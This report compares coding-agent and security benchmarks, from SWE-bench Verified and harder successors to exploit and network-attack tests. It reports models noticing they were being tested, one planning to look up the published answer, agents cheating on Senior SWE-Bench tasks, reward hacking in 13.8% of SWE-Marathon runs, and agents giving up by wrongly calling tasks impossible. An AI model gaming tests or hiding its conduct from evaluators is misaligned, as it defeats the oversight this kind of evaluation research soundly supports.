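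The choice of models also makes the trend hard to judge. GPT-5, the only OpenAI model, came late in the period and did badly on code quality, which lowers the end of the trend line. The Claude models also differ in size and price. Counting accepted patches misses some kinds of progress, too. If a model stops making functional errors but still writes untidy code, no more of its patches are accepted until it also writes tidier code. Five models are probably too few to show whether acceptance was rising slowly, in steps or hardly at all.

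The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, one of the four METR researchers, argues that even a tenfold gap of this kind would close quickly because AI capabilities double every three to six months. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about six times as long when measured by tests as when measured by maintainers' decisions. Closing a sixfold gap takes about 2.6 doublings, or 8 to 16 months at that speed. This estimate assumes that models improve at writing patches maintainers accept as fast as they improve on other measures, and METR's data don't establish whether they do.

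### Evidence on newer models

METR does not appear to have repeated the study with models released in 2026. Its *Notes*, a list of its smaller studies, includes no repeat up to mid-November. The five models in the study scored far below today's leading models on Verified, and some newer benchmarks grade code quality directly. Subtracting 24 points from a current score of 95% would be wrong, because nobody has measured the gap for models at that level.

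The closest comparison uses software tools instead of maintainers. In *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026) gave 300 SWE-bench tasks to an older and a newer model from each of two companies. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 133 tasks, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 solved 108. DeepSeek V3.2 also solved 133, while the older DeepSeek R1 solved 79.

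To compare quality fairly, Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that both the older and newer model from a company had solved, 71 for Claude and 56 for DeepSeek. They checked the patches with two programs that search code for security flaws, likely errors and features that make it hard to maintain. Neither program showed a statistically significant improvement in the newer models' patches.

This is weak evidence that quality has stayed the same. For most tasks, the security and error checker found no difference between the two patches, which left little room for the newer model to do better. These tools also cannot judge some things a maintainer would, such as whether a fix suits the project's design. But the results suggest that a model can resolve more tasks without writing cleaner code.

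Patches that maintainers merge may still need fixing later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from five coding agents and 5,044 human ones from the same popular projects and period. The odds that a merged pull request later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10% of human pull requests needed one, about 15% of the agents' would. The agents may have worked on different kinds of tasks, so the difference may not be due to the quality of their code. In 69.6% of cases the same agent wrote the fix, which limits the extra work for people, although someone may still have to notice the fault and review the repair.

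## What scores above 90% signify: harder benchmarks and output at firms

A score of 95% on SWE-bench Verified means only that the agent's patches passed the tests on about 475 of 500 mostly small repairs. Other evidence is needed before a company can expect the agent to handle most repairs in its own software, a researcher can conclude that the model is better than one that scored 93%, or a regulator can conclude that AI can now do a software engineer's job.

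A model that scores above 90% on Verified can score much lower on other tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2% on Verified in Vals AI's tests. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports a score of 47.5% for the same model on FrontierCode 1.1, which also grades the quality of the code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports 16.2% on tasks from companies' private software. The harnesses also differed, but harness effects are far too small to explain a gap of 80 points.

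Five newer benchmarks each change mainly one condition. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a maintainer would merge the code. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports separate scores for code that works and code that is also well designed. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses projects that would take an expert weeks. Real-SWE uses private company code, and SWE Atlas (Raghavendra and colleagues) tests work other than fixing issues.

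| Benchmark and maker | Tasks | Grader | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode, Cognition | 150 in the first version | Tests, limits on what the patch may change, and an AI reviewer | 53.3% in September (version 1.1), 45.5% in October (version 2.0) |
| Senior SWE-Bench, Snorkel AI | 100, of which 88 count | Checks of the running program, task checklists and a "taste judge" | 29.1% in July |
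| SWE-Marathon, Abundant | 20 | Hidden tests, speed requirements and, for some apps, an AI agent that operates them | Under 30% in June |
| Real-SWE, Specific Labs | 10 | Automatic checks of the required behavior | 38.8% in September |
| SWE Atlas, Scale AI | 284 | Tests and an AI judge with checklists written by engineers | 43.5% |

The makers of the harder benchmarks all benefit if the established ones look too easy. Cognition sells the coding agent Devin and ranks its own models on FrontierCode. Scale AI, Snorkel AI and Abundant sell data or test environments to AI developers, and Specific Labs licenses private code from companies. Low scores help all of them find customers, so it matters how much of each low score comes from the condition the benchmark was meant to test.

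### Models that tie near 90%

Terminal-Bench, which tests work that agents do by typing commands, shows how little scores around 90% reveal about harder tasks. One task in version 4 is to rewrite part of a Python library so that it gives the same answers at least 5,000 times faster. Cognition published these scores in September 2026:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
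| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |

On the older version, the six models score within 4.5 points of each other, and Cognition's own SWE-2 comes first. On the newer version, the range is almost 38 points, and SWE-2 is a distant fourth. From the older scores alone, a researcher would probably have called the models equal. The seven models that Vals AI measured at 95% or higher on Verified could differ just as much on harder work.

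A benchmark with a low top score does not necessarily separate models better, though. On FrontierCode 1.1, the same six models scored between 44.2% and 53.3%.

### Code that works and code that fits the project

METR had maintainers review finished patches, but the maintainers who worked on FrontierCode wrote down their standards in advance. More than 20 of them built tasks from 36 open-source projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They marked a criterion as a *blocker* if failing it would stop them from merging a patch. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch scores the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets.

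Several of the checks address known weaknesses of hidden tests. The grading program runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail, since a test that passes there can't detect the bug. It also checks that the patch makes only necessary changes. If a correct patch uses an unexpected function name, a language model adapts the tests to it, so a fault like the one in Verified's pylint task would do less harm here.

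In one task, the agent has to create a function named `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning that a C++ program prints. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and sent the others directly to the error output. Users would see the correct text, so an ordinary test would pass. But if a programmer later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the file would contain only the first line of each of these warnings. The maintainer had classed this fault as a blocker, which means it must be fixed before the code can be accepted.

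Opus 4.8 led in June with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 51.8% on all 150. These sets are nested, so its score on the easiest 50 must have been about

3 × 51.8% − 2 × 34.3% = 86.8%

if the same settings gave its best result on each set. The low headline figures therefore depend heavily on which tasks Cognition reports. On a third of FrontierCode, a model from June already did nearly as well as on older benchmarks, even by the maintainers' standards.

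Revisions to the benchmark also matter. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 46.5% for Opus 4.8 on the 100 hardest tasks of version 1.1, 12 points higher than a month earlier. It also reports that Opus 4.8 scored 84.4% on a multilingual version of SWE-bench. GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by only about two points on that multilingual version (76.8% to 74.5%), but by 18.5 points on FrontierCode (43.0% to 24.5%).

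Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October. It draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers than version 1.1, and its reference patches change 89% more lines on average. Some new criteria test thoroughness. If an issue describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall |
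|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |

SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among the eight models listed, but its score dropped by almost exactly as much as that of Kimi K3, the model Cognition trained it from. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one, so the benefit of Cognition's training carried over to the new tasks. The fall in rank is therefore weak evidence that Cognition tuned SWE-2 to the older tasks. Cognition's decision to publish the result also counts somewhat against the suspicion that it favors its own model.

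Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't examine them or check its claim that its graders make 81% fewer errors than those of other leading benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the benchmark "Not enough info". *Working at the frontier*, a customer story on Anthropic's website, gives a little supporting evidence from daily use, though Anthropic makes the model, Claude Fable 5. It says Cognition's team suspected a bug when Fable 5 scored about 30% on the hardest tasks, three times the previous Opus model's score, but then found that the score matched their own experience of working with the model.

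Besides changing the standard of quality, FrontierCode uses task descriptions a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro and covers three times as many programming languages. Its scores alone can't show how many patches failed because of poor quality and how many didn't work.

### Why GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 change places

Senior SWE-Bench comes closer to isolating quality, because it grades the same attempts in two ways. The *basic solve rate* counts solutions that work. The *tasteful solve rate* also takes into account the taste judge's score and the design preferences in each task's checklist. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of working solutions that were also well designed:

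| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate | Well-designed share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |

GPT-5.5 produced the most working solutions, but only about a quarter of them met the design standard. Fable 5 produced fewer, but nearly two-thirds of them met it. A program can work even if the agent copied a function the project already had or put new code where no maintainer would look for it. Tests don't penalize either flaw, so GPT-5.5 ranks first of the four when only working code counts but last when design counts too. METR's maintainers had found a similar weakness in the older GPT-5.

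Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 has a different cause. Fable 5 produced more working solutions, but the share of working solutions that met the design standard was the same for both models.

With 88 tasks, chance could account for some of these differences. Fable 5's tasteful solve rate has a standard error of about 4.8 points, which is larger than its lead over Opus 4.8. Its 13-point lead over GPT-5.5 is about twice the standard error of the difference, while GPT-5.5's 10-point lead in basic solve rate is 1.4 times the standard error. The design results also depend on Snorkel AI's idea of good taste. A company that cares mainly about working prototypes could reasonably prefer GPT-5.5.

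Ehrenberg also looked for signs that the models detected that they were being tested, such as mentions of hidden tests. These signs appeared in 49% of Fable 5's attempts, compared with 16.7% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for GPT-5.5. In one attempt, Fable 5's output included a guess that the task matched a published change and a plan to check whether it could look that change up. Snorkel AI then limited internet access to an approved list of sites and dropped the 12 tasks on which an agent had managed to cheat. An agent that detects a test may behave differently in ordinary work, so buyers have another reason to examine real output.

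### Projects that would take an expert weeks

Reviewers expected only three tasks in Verified to take an engineer more than four hours. Desai and colleagues report estimates that the 20 projects in SWE-Marathon would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. In one, the agent has to write a compiler, which turns program text into something a computer can run, and match an established compiler on 896 tests. Others include building a chat service like Slack and rewriting a 70,000-line Java program in Rust.

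The researchers tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each combination had five attempts per task, with time limits of 2 to 10 hours, and none succeeded in more than 30% of attempts. Agents often failed because they checked their own work poorly, declared the task impossible or stopped too early.

High scores on short tasks are compatible with low scores on long ones. Suppose a project consists of 40 steps, every step must succeed, and the agent has the same chance of success *s* at each. It then completes the project with probability *s*⁴⁰:

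| Success at each step | Success at the whole project |
|---|---|
| 95% | 13% |
| 97% | 30% |
| 99% | 67% |

Real agents can notice and repair earlier mistakes, so this is not a forecast. It does show why checking one's own work is so important in a long project, and why small differences near the top of a short benchmark can matter if they are real.

The SWE-Marathon result has limits. A program that does most of a task still counts as a failure if it misses any required check. The five attempts at each task are not independent, so with only 20 tasks, the standard error of a 30% score could be about 5 to 10 points. Stronger models have also come out since June. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a newer test with 34 long tasks, such as rebuilding Git in another programming language. It allows up to 20 hours per task and scores each from 0 to 100% rather than as pass or fail.

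Long runs also give agents more opportunity for *reward hacking*, or trying to get a passing grade without doing the intended work. Desai and colleagues examined the records of all 1,300 attempts with the help of an AI judge and found reward hacking in 13.8% of them, including unsuccessful hacks. This rate may matter as much as the success rate to someone who plans to leave an agent working overnight.

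### Private code and vague business requests

In Real-SWE, Specific Labs tests agents on private code that it licenses from companies. In one task, billing reopens on Monday and every invoice is coming out untaxed. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a price from an outside tax service, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt everywhere. The agent has to work out where these rules belong in the code, connect the tax service, and report a refused address without stopping the invoice.

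Eight combinations of model and harness attempted ten such tasks eight times each. Claude Fable 5.1 came first, succeeding in 31 of its 80 attempts (38.8%), followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 13 successes. Each task accounts for ten percentage points of the score, so replacing one or two could change the whole order. The results are better evidence that all the models often fail at this kind of work than evidence that one model is better than another.

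Claude Opus 4.6 scored only about five points lower on SWE-bench Pro's commercial set than on its public one, so private code is probably not the main obstacle. Real-SWE's requests are also brief, its business rules are complicated, and many of its tasks involve several connected services.

Scores can also stay high in a less familiar setting. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave 17 models 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a popular toolkit for building websites that uses a different language from the tasks in Verified. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 attempts, or 92%, and Kimi K3 in 90%. The same two models scored 38.8% and 18.8% on Real-SWE. Models that score high on Verified seem to do well on some other well-known software too, but not on a company's complicated billing rules.

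### Questions, tests and refactoring

Programmers use agents for more than fixing bugs and adding features. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) examines 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used agents in JetBrains programming tools. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro but well under half of the engineers' messages. In the rest of their messages, the engineers asked the agent to explain code, answer questions, plan, review, refactor or run something.

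SWE Atlas covers three of these other kinds of work: 124 questions about code, 90 test-writing tasks and 70 refactorings. GPT-5.4 scored 43.5% overall with OpenAI's Codex harness, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 41.9% with Anthropic's Claude Code. Both succeeded in all three attempts on only 29.2% of the tasks.

Models have to base their answers on experiments as well as on reading the code. In one task, a user of an email service asks why replies sometimes reach the wrong person. GPT-5.4 ran the program, created two contacts with the same reply address, and showed that replies went to the wrong account. It failed because it never tested what happens when no contact matches, which the checklist required. Failing a useful answer for one omission may seem harsh, and the pass rates depend partly on such all-or-nothing rules.

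For test writing, the graders run the agent's tests on working code and again after disabling the part under test. Good tests pass the first time and fail the second. For refactoring, they run the project's tests to make sure nothing has changed for users, and then an AI judge checks the structure of the new code.

Raghavendra and colleagues compared models on a common harness. Every model would pass 60% to 80% of the refactorings if only the tests counted, but the best score under the full rules was 38.6%. Models often left old definitions in place or removed only some of the duplicated code. Both results come from the same patches, as in Senior SWE-Bench, so the gap must come from the stricter grading. An AI judge also makes mistakes, but three experts reviewed each task, and the team removed checks that at least two of them considered invalid, ambiguous or too narrow.

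### How much the demands of five benchmarks differ

Two benchmarks described as tests of bug fixing may contain quite different work. In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) compared the reference patches of 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks. They describe each patch by its spread, novelty and centrality. They also ran three Claude and three Qwen models on every task, for a total of 14,922 runs.

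*Spread* is how widely the patch is distributed. One measure is the share of the project's folders that it reaches. Another is how evenly it divides its changed lines among *n* files:

*H* = −(1/log₂ *n*) Σ *pₖ* log₂ *pₖ*

where *pₖ* is the share of the changed lines in file *k*. A patch with half its lines in each of two files scores 1, one with a 90/10 division scores 0.47, and the researchers set the value for a single file to 0.

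*Novelty* is the number of lines added divided by the total number of lines added or removed. A patch that only adds code scores 1, and one that replaces ten lines with ten others scores 0.5.

*Centrality* combines four measures of the code that the patch changes: how many other parts of the program use it, how many parts it uses, how often programmers have recently changed it, and how large and complex it is.

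Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these three properties. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite differed on all three, though both consist mainly of bug fixes. The three benchmarks for new features also differed, probably because of how their makers built them. FeatureBench removes code from a working program for the agent to restore, so nearly all the changes are additions. FeatBench includes only changes to existing functions. FEA-Bench uses changes that add functions or other components, and gives the agent a description of how other code will call them.

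Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the six models, solved 1,083 tasks, or 44%. It had scored 80.8% on Verified in Anthropic's tests. If it did equally well on those 500 tasks here, it solved only about a third of the rest. All six models tended to do better when the reference patch was concentrated in a small area and touched less central code. Many of Verified's patches change a single file, so a company whose typical change crosses several parts of a program should expect a lower success rate than the Verified score.

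These links are modest, ranging from 0.14 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Shayanfar and colleagues did not adjust them for differences between the benchmarks, and FEA-Bench alone supplies more than half the tasks. All the tasks are in Python. The study therefore can't predict whether an agent will succeed at a particular change, but a company can calculate the same measures for its own past changes and see which benchmark they most resemble.

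### More pull requests, fewer extra releases

Output at firms measures value to a buyer more directly than benchmarks do, although it reflects people and agents working together. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise.

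This is good evidence that AI can greatly increase the amount of code a real company produces without a surge in serious failures, but weaker evidence that the firm got twice as much useful work done. Developers who have to double their output may divide the same work into more pull requests or choose easier tasks. Counting reversals also leaves out many faults, because programmers often repair a flawed change instead of undoing it. If the share of pull requests that are reversed stays the same while pull requests double, the number of reversals doubles too.

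Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. At the upper figure, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

The two results are compatible, because a pull request comes before a release. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code, test the whole product and persuade people to use it. If, for example, writing code takes up 40% of the work on a release and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, the total time falls to 60% + 40%/2.8, or about 74% of the original. The firm could then make about 35% more releases, close to the increase that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found. A large gain in coding can therefore lead to a modest gain in finished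 software, though a 30% increase in releases would still be valuable to most firms.

### Which claims a 95% score supports

The table applies to a score of about 95% on SWE-bench Verified from a run without internet access or later project history.

| Claim about the agent | Does the score support it? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It can usually make small, clearly described repairs in popular Python projects so that the tests pass. | Yes | The score measures this directly, though weak tests and memorized answers may raise it somewhat. |
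| It is much better at such repairs than agents that scored 33% in 2024. | Yes | The gap is far larger than the measured effects of chance and memory. |
| It will do similar work well in other popular software. | Partly | Leading models passed 92% of attempts on Rails tasks, but Opus 4.6 solved only 44% of tasks across five benchmarks. |
| Maintainers would merge its patches. | Partly | Passing the tests is necessary, but METR's maintainers rejected many passing patches from older models, and Ehrenberg found large differences in design. |
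| It is better than an agent that scored 93% or 94%. | No | Chance and harnesses can produce such gaps, and models that tie near 90% can differ greatly on harder tasks. |
| It can finish a project of several weeks alone. | No | No agent that Desai and colleagues tested succeeded in more than 30% of attempts. |
| It will solve about 95% of a company's own programming tasks. | No | The best agent in Specific Labs' tests solved 38.8%. |
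| It can do the rest of a programmer's work equally well. | No | The best agent that Raghavendra and colleagues tested scored 43.5% on questions, test writing and refactoring. |
| A firm that adopts it will release far more software. | No | Demirer, Musolff and Yang found 30% more releases despite much larger gains in coding activity. |

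## Vulnerability benchmarks built on known and planted flaws

An agent that repairs ordinary bugs well may still be poor at security work. In 2025, three small models trained specifically for SWE-bench tasks solved at most 2% of the tasks in *CyberGym*, while the best general-purpose models solved about a fifth. Researchers therefore test security skills separately. Most of their benchmarks use known or deliberately planted flaws, so that the correct answers are available for grading.

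*CyberGym* and *ExploitGym* use large collections of old flaws. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) is a smaller test that also measures partial progress toward an exploit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, simulates whole company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. DARPA, the US military's research agency, planted flaws in real software for its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that ended in August 2025.

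| Test | Size | What the agent receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 known flaws | The code before the fix and a short description of the flaw | An input that triggers the flaw |
| ExploitGym | 898 known flaws | The code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | Using that flaw to obtain a protected secret |
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in one browser engine | The code, a description and the fix | Up to 16 graded steps toward a full exploit |
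| AISI's cyber ranges | One network per range, with 10 or so attempts per model | A goal and, in the earlier ranges, initial access to the network | Reaching the goal |
| AI Cyber Challenge | 63 flaws, nearly all planted | A whole project or a recent change to it | An input that triggers a flaw, or a patch that removes it |

### Reproducing a known flaw

The flaws in *CyberGym* come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service. The median flaw description has 24 words, and the median project has 387,491 lines of code. To grade an attempt, a program runs the agent's input on the versions of the software from just before and just after the flaw was fixed. The input has to trigger an error in the old version and none in the new one. If both versions fail, the agent has triggered a different flaw and gets no credit.

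This method needs no human judge, but it works only for errors that a program can detect, mostly memory errors in C and C++ software. For example, it would not detect a flaw that makes a website show one customer another customer's invoices.

The published scores are out of date. GPT-5 had the best result in 2025, 22.0% on a sample of 300 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9% of the full set. By May 2026, *ExploitGym* considered Claude Opus 4.6 so good at reproducing flaws that it used the model to write triggering inputs for those that lacked them.

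### Turning a known flaw into an exploit

*ExploitGym* gives the agent an input that already triggers the flaw, which is what agents must produce in *CyberGym*. Its tasks cover 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine), and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. Each test machine holds a randomly generated secret that the agent cannot read by legitimate means. An agent succeeds if it submits the secret and an AI judge, after reading the record of the run, concludes that the agent used the intended flaw.

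The agents had one attempt of up to two hours per task. The researchers first switched off the standard defences that make exploits harder, then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

| Model | Obtained the secret | Used the intended flaw | Also succeeded with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
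| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, or 17.5%, but a perfect score may be impossible. Some of the flaws may not be exploitable, and nobody has a confirmed solution for every task. All the models together solved 239 tasks, including some solved in six-hour runs.

The researchers regard the difference between the first two columns as a separate sign of ability. Mythos Preview obtained the secret through a flaw other than the intended one in 69 of its runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90. Usually the agent found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the intended one. Sometimes it concluded that the intended flaw was useless and searched the program again. These runs are closer to a test of discovery than the official score is, although an agent may have remembered a published flaw in an old version of the software.

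Because the judge decides which column a run belongs in, the researchers compared two AI judges with human experts on 58 runs. The judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58, while the one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted the other two. Only the Claude judge graded the Mythos Preview runs, so the count of 157 may be slightly too high.

Lee and Brumley measured how far an agent gets before it fails. They chose 41 flaws in V8, kept the browser's normal defences on, and gave the agent both a description of each flaw and its fix. A program checks each of 16 steps without an AI judge. The table groups the steps into five levels and counts a flaw towards each level the model reached in any of three attempts.

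| Level reached | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside the engine's protected area | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Gained some control outside that area | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 37 to 27 on triggering flaws and by 18 to 0 on full exploits, or 18 to 1 if we count a run in which GPT-5.5 used OpenAI's Codex harness. A reproduction score can therefore hide a very large difference in what two models could do with a flaw. The first row shows little because the supplied fix tells the agent which lines are faulty.

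Mythos Preview also scored quite differently on the V8 engine in the two benchmarks. It exploited 18 of 41 flaws (44%) in *ExploitBench* but 38 of 185 (21%) in *ExploitGym*, where the defences were off. With the defences on, 17 of those 38 exploits still worked. *ExploitBench* supplied the fix and counted the best of three attempts, which helps explain its higher figure. The choice of flaws probably matters too, because *ExploitGym* includes many that fuzzing programs found and that may have little security impact.

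Both papers appeared in May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, so current models may score much higher. *ExploitGym* ran its tests with the companies' safety filters switched off under special agreements. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress toward an exploit on any task.

### Attacks of many steps on simulated networks

An intruder in a company's network usually has to get past several machines, each with its own obstacles. AISI's cyber ranges test whether an agent can do this without help. Experts build a network of simulated machines, and the agent has to reach a goal, such as protected data.

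AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete, while its Cooling Tower range simulates an industrial control system and takes seven, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026. AISI reported in May that a newer version of the model solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The agent started with access to the network. AISI notes that its ranges at that stage had no active defenders, defensive software or penalty for setting off alerts.

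Those results are already out of date. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder range with stronger security controls. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing.

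GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions is probably above 78%, because a model with that rate would win 12 runs in a row only about 5% of the time. But the conditions favoured the model. Thesis9 reports that a setup error gave it a head start and that no security team was watching the network. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards.

Unlike in the earlier ranges, AISI did not plant a route to the goal in Zero Energy, so the models had to find one themselves. Finding one is stronger evidence of independent searching than completing a prepared sequence, but it does not necessarily mean that the models found new flaws in widely used software. A route through a network can also depend on weak settings or on known flaws that nobody has fixed.

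### What DARPA's teams found and fixed

The AI Cyber Challenge tested complete automatic systems, which combined language models with older tools such as fuzzing programs. In the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the competition, reports that each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The 48 scored tasks were based on 24 open-source projects. In 16 tasks, the system had to search a whole project, and in the other 32 it received a recent change and had to judge whether the change had introduced a flaw.

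The organizers wrote most of the flaws, modelling them on older ones, so that the new flaws could not have been in any language model's training data. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and fixed 43, which is 68% of the total and 80% of those found. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37% and fixed 25%.

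The teams together found 54 of the planted flaws. DARPA first announced that there were 70 and later corrected the number to 63. The correction alone raised the discovery rate from 77% to 86%. Because 54 is a combined total, each system may have found far fewer.

Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, an older method that uses no language model, on the same projects to see how much of the result depended on AI. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws (30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java). The comparison favours fuzzing somewhat, because the researchers ran it only on the parts of each project they knew contained a flaw.

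The teams also found 22 flaws that this fuzzing missed, and the researchers credit language models with most of that advantage. Some of these flaws appear only when the input follows a complicated format, which random changes rarely produce. But 15 of the 22 were in tasks that showed the system a recent code change, so it knew roughly where to look.

The teams' ranking is a poor guide to their systems' technical ability. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits, largely because its system kept running. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space, and several systems seem to have stopped working soon after receiving it. Zhang and colleagues caution that a system may have missed a flaw because of a crash or a scheduling decision rather than a lack of technical ability.

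Two simple repair agents also tried to fix the planted flaws. Experts judged 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code wrong, and 26 of 57 from the other agent, though all had passed the automatic checks. Some of the wrong patches hid the symptom, and others changed what the program did. Weak tests are evidently as much of a problem for security fixes as for the repairs in SWE-bench.

Because the projects were real, the systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, including one that the software's maintainers had found and fixed at the same time. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in 10 projects, and the teams had supplied patches for 12 of them. The organizers had partly planned for such finds by including eight tasks with no planted flaw, so that the systems could look for real ones.

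DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, which is much less than the cost of finding one new flaw. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the figure as the cost per success, where a success could be a demonstration of a flaw, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a bundle of these. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 distinct planted flaws, but that total also paid for the patches and for seven teams doing much of the same work.

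### Why success on known flaws is weak evidence of discovery

A description of a flaw saves an agent most of the search for it. *CyberGym* tested GPT-4.1 with different amounts of information. The model triggered the target flaw in 3.5% of tasks when it had only the code, and in 9.4% when it also had a short description. Its success rate rose further when it also saw where the program had failed, or the fix itself. In *BountyBench*, OpenAI's Codex likewise exploited far more flaws with the details than it detected without them.

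Even when a benchmark task doesn't describe the flaw, it reveals that the code contains one. Someone searching ordinary software doesn't have this information, so false alarms become a serious problem. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, of which five are flawed. An agent that recognises 80% of the flawed functions and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones will produce 4 correct reports and about 20 false ones, so only about 17% of its reports will be correct. The same agent would score 80% on a benchmark made up entirely of flawed functions, which would not measure its false alarms. Agents can avoid many false alarms by demonstrating each flaw before reporting it, but some kinds of flaw are hard to demonstrate.

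Google's fuzzing programs had already found most of the flaws in *CyberGym*. The benchmark therefore can't measure well how a model performs on flaws that such programs miss, which is where a model would be most useful.

Finally, the model may remember the flaw. Public databases describe old vulnerabilities, and the fixes are in the projects' histories. *CyberGym*'s developers looked for an effect by comparing flaws published before and after each model's training cutoff:

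| Model | Success on earlier flaws | Success on later flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% of 1,365 | 2.8% of 142 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and three of the four models did slightly better on the later flaws. Memory therefore probably had no large effect on these models' scores, but the later groups are small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 12.5% is based on 11 successes, so its true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 20%. The result also can't be extended to current models, because all the flaws in *CyberGym* were public by April 2025. A model trained on data from 2026 may have seen every one of them, and there are no later flaws to compare.

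For *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley tried to make memorized exploits less useful. Their grading program changes the layout of the computer's memory between checks, so an agent cannot pass by copying fixed values from a published exploit. None of the 429 submissions they found with such values earned credit. In the records they examined, agents seemed to recall general methods, as a human expert would, rather than complete solutions. But an agent could still remember how someone exploited a particular flaw and adapt that approach, which Lee and Brumley do not claim to have ruled out.

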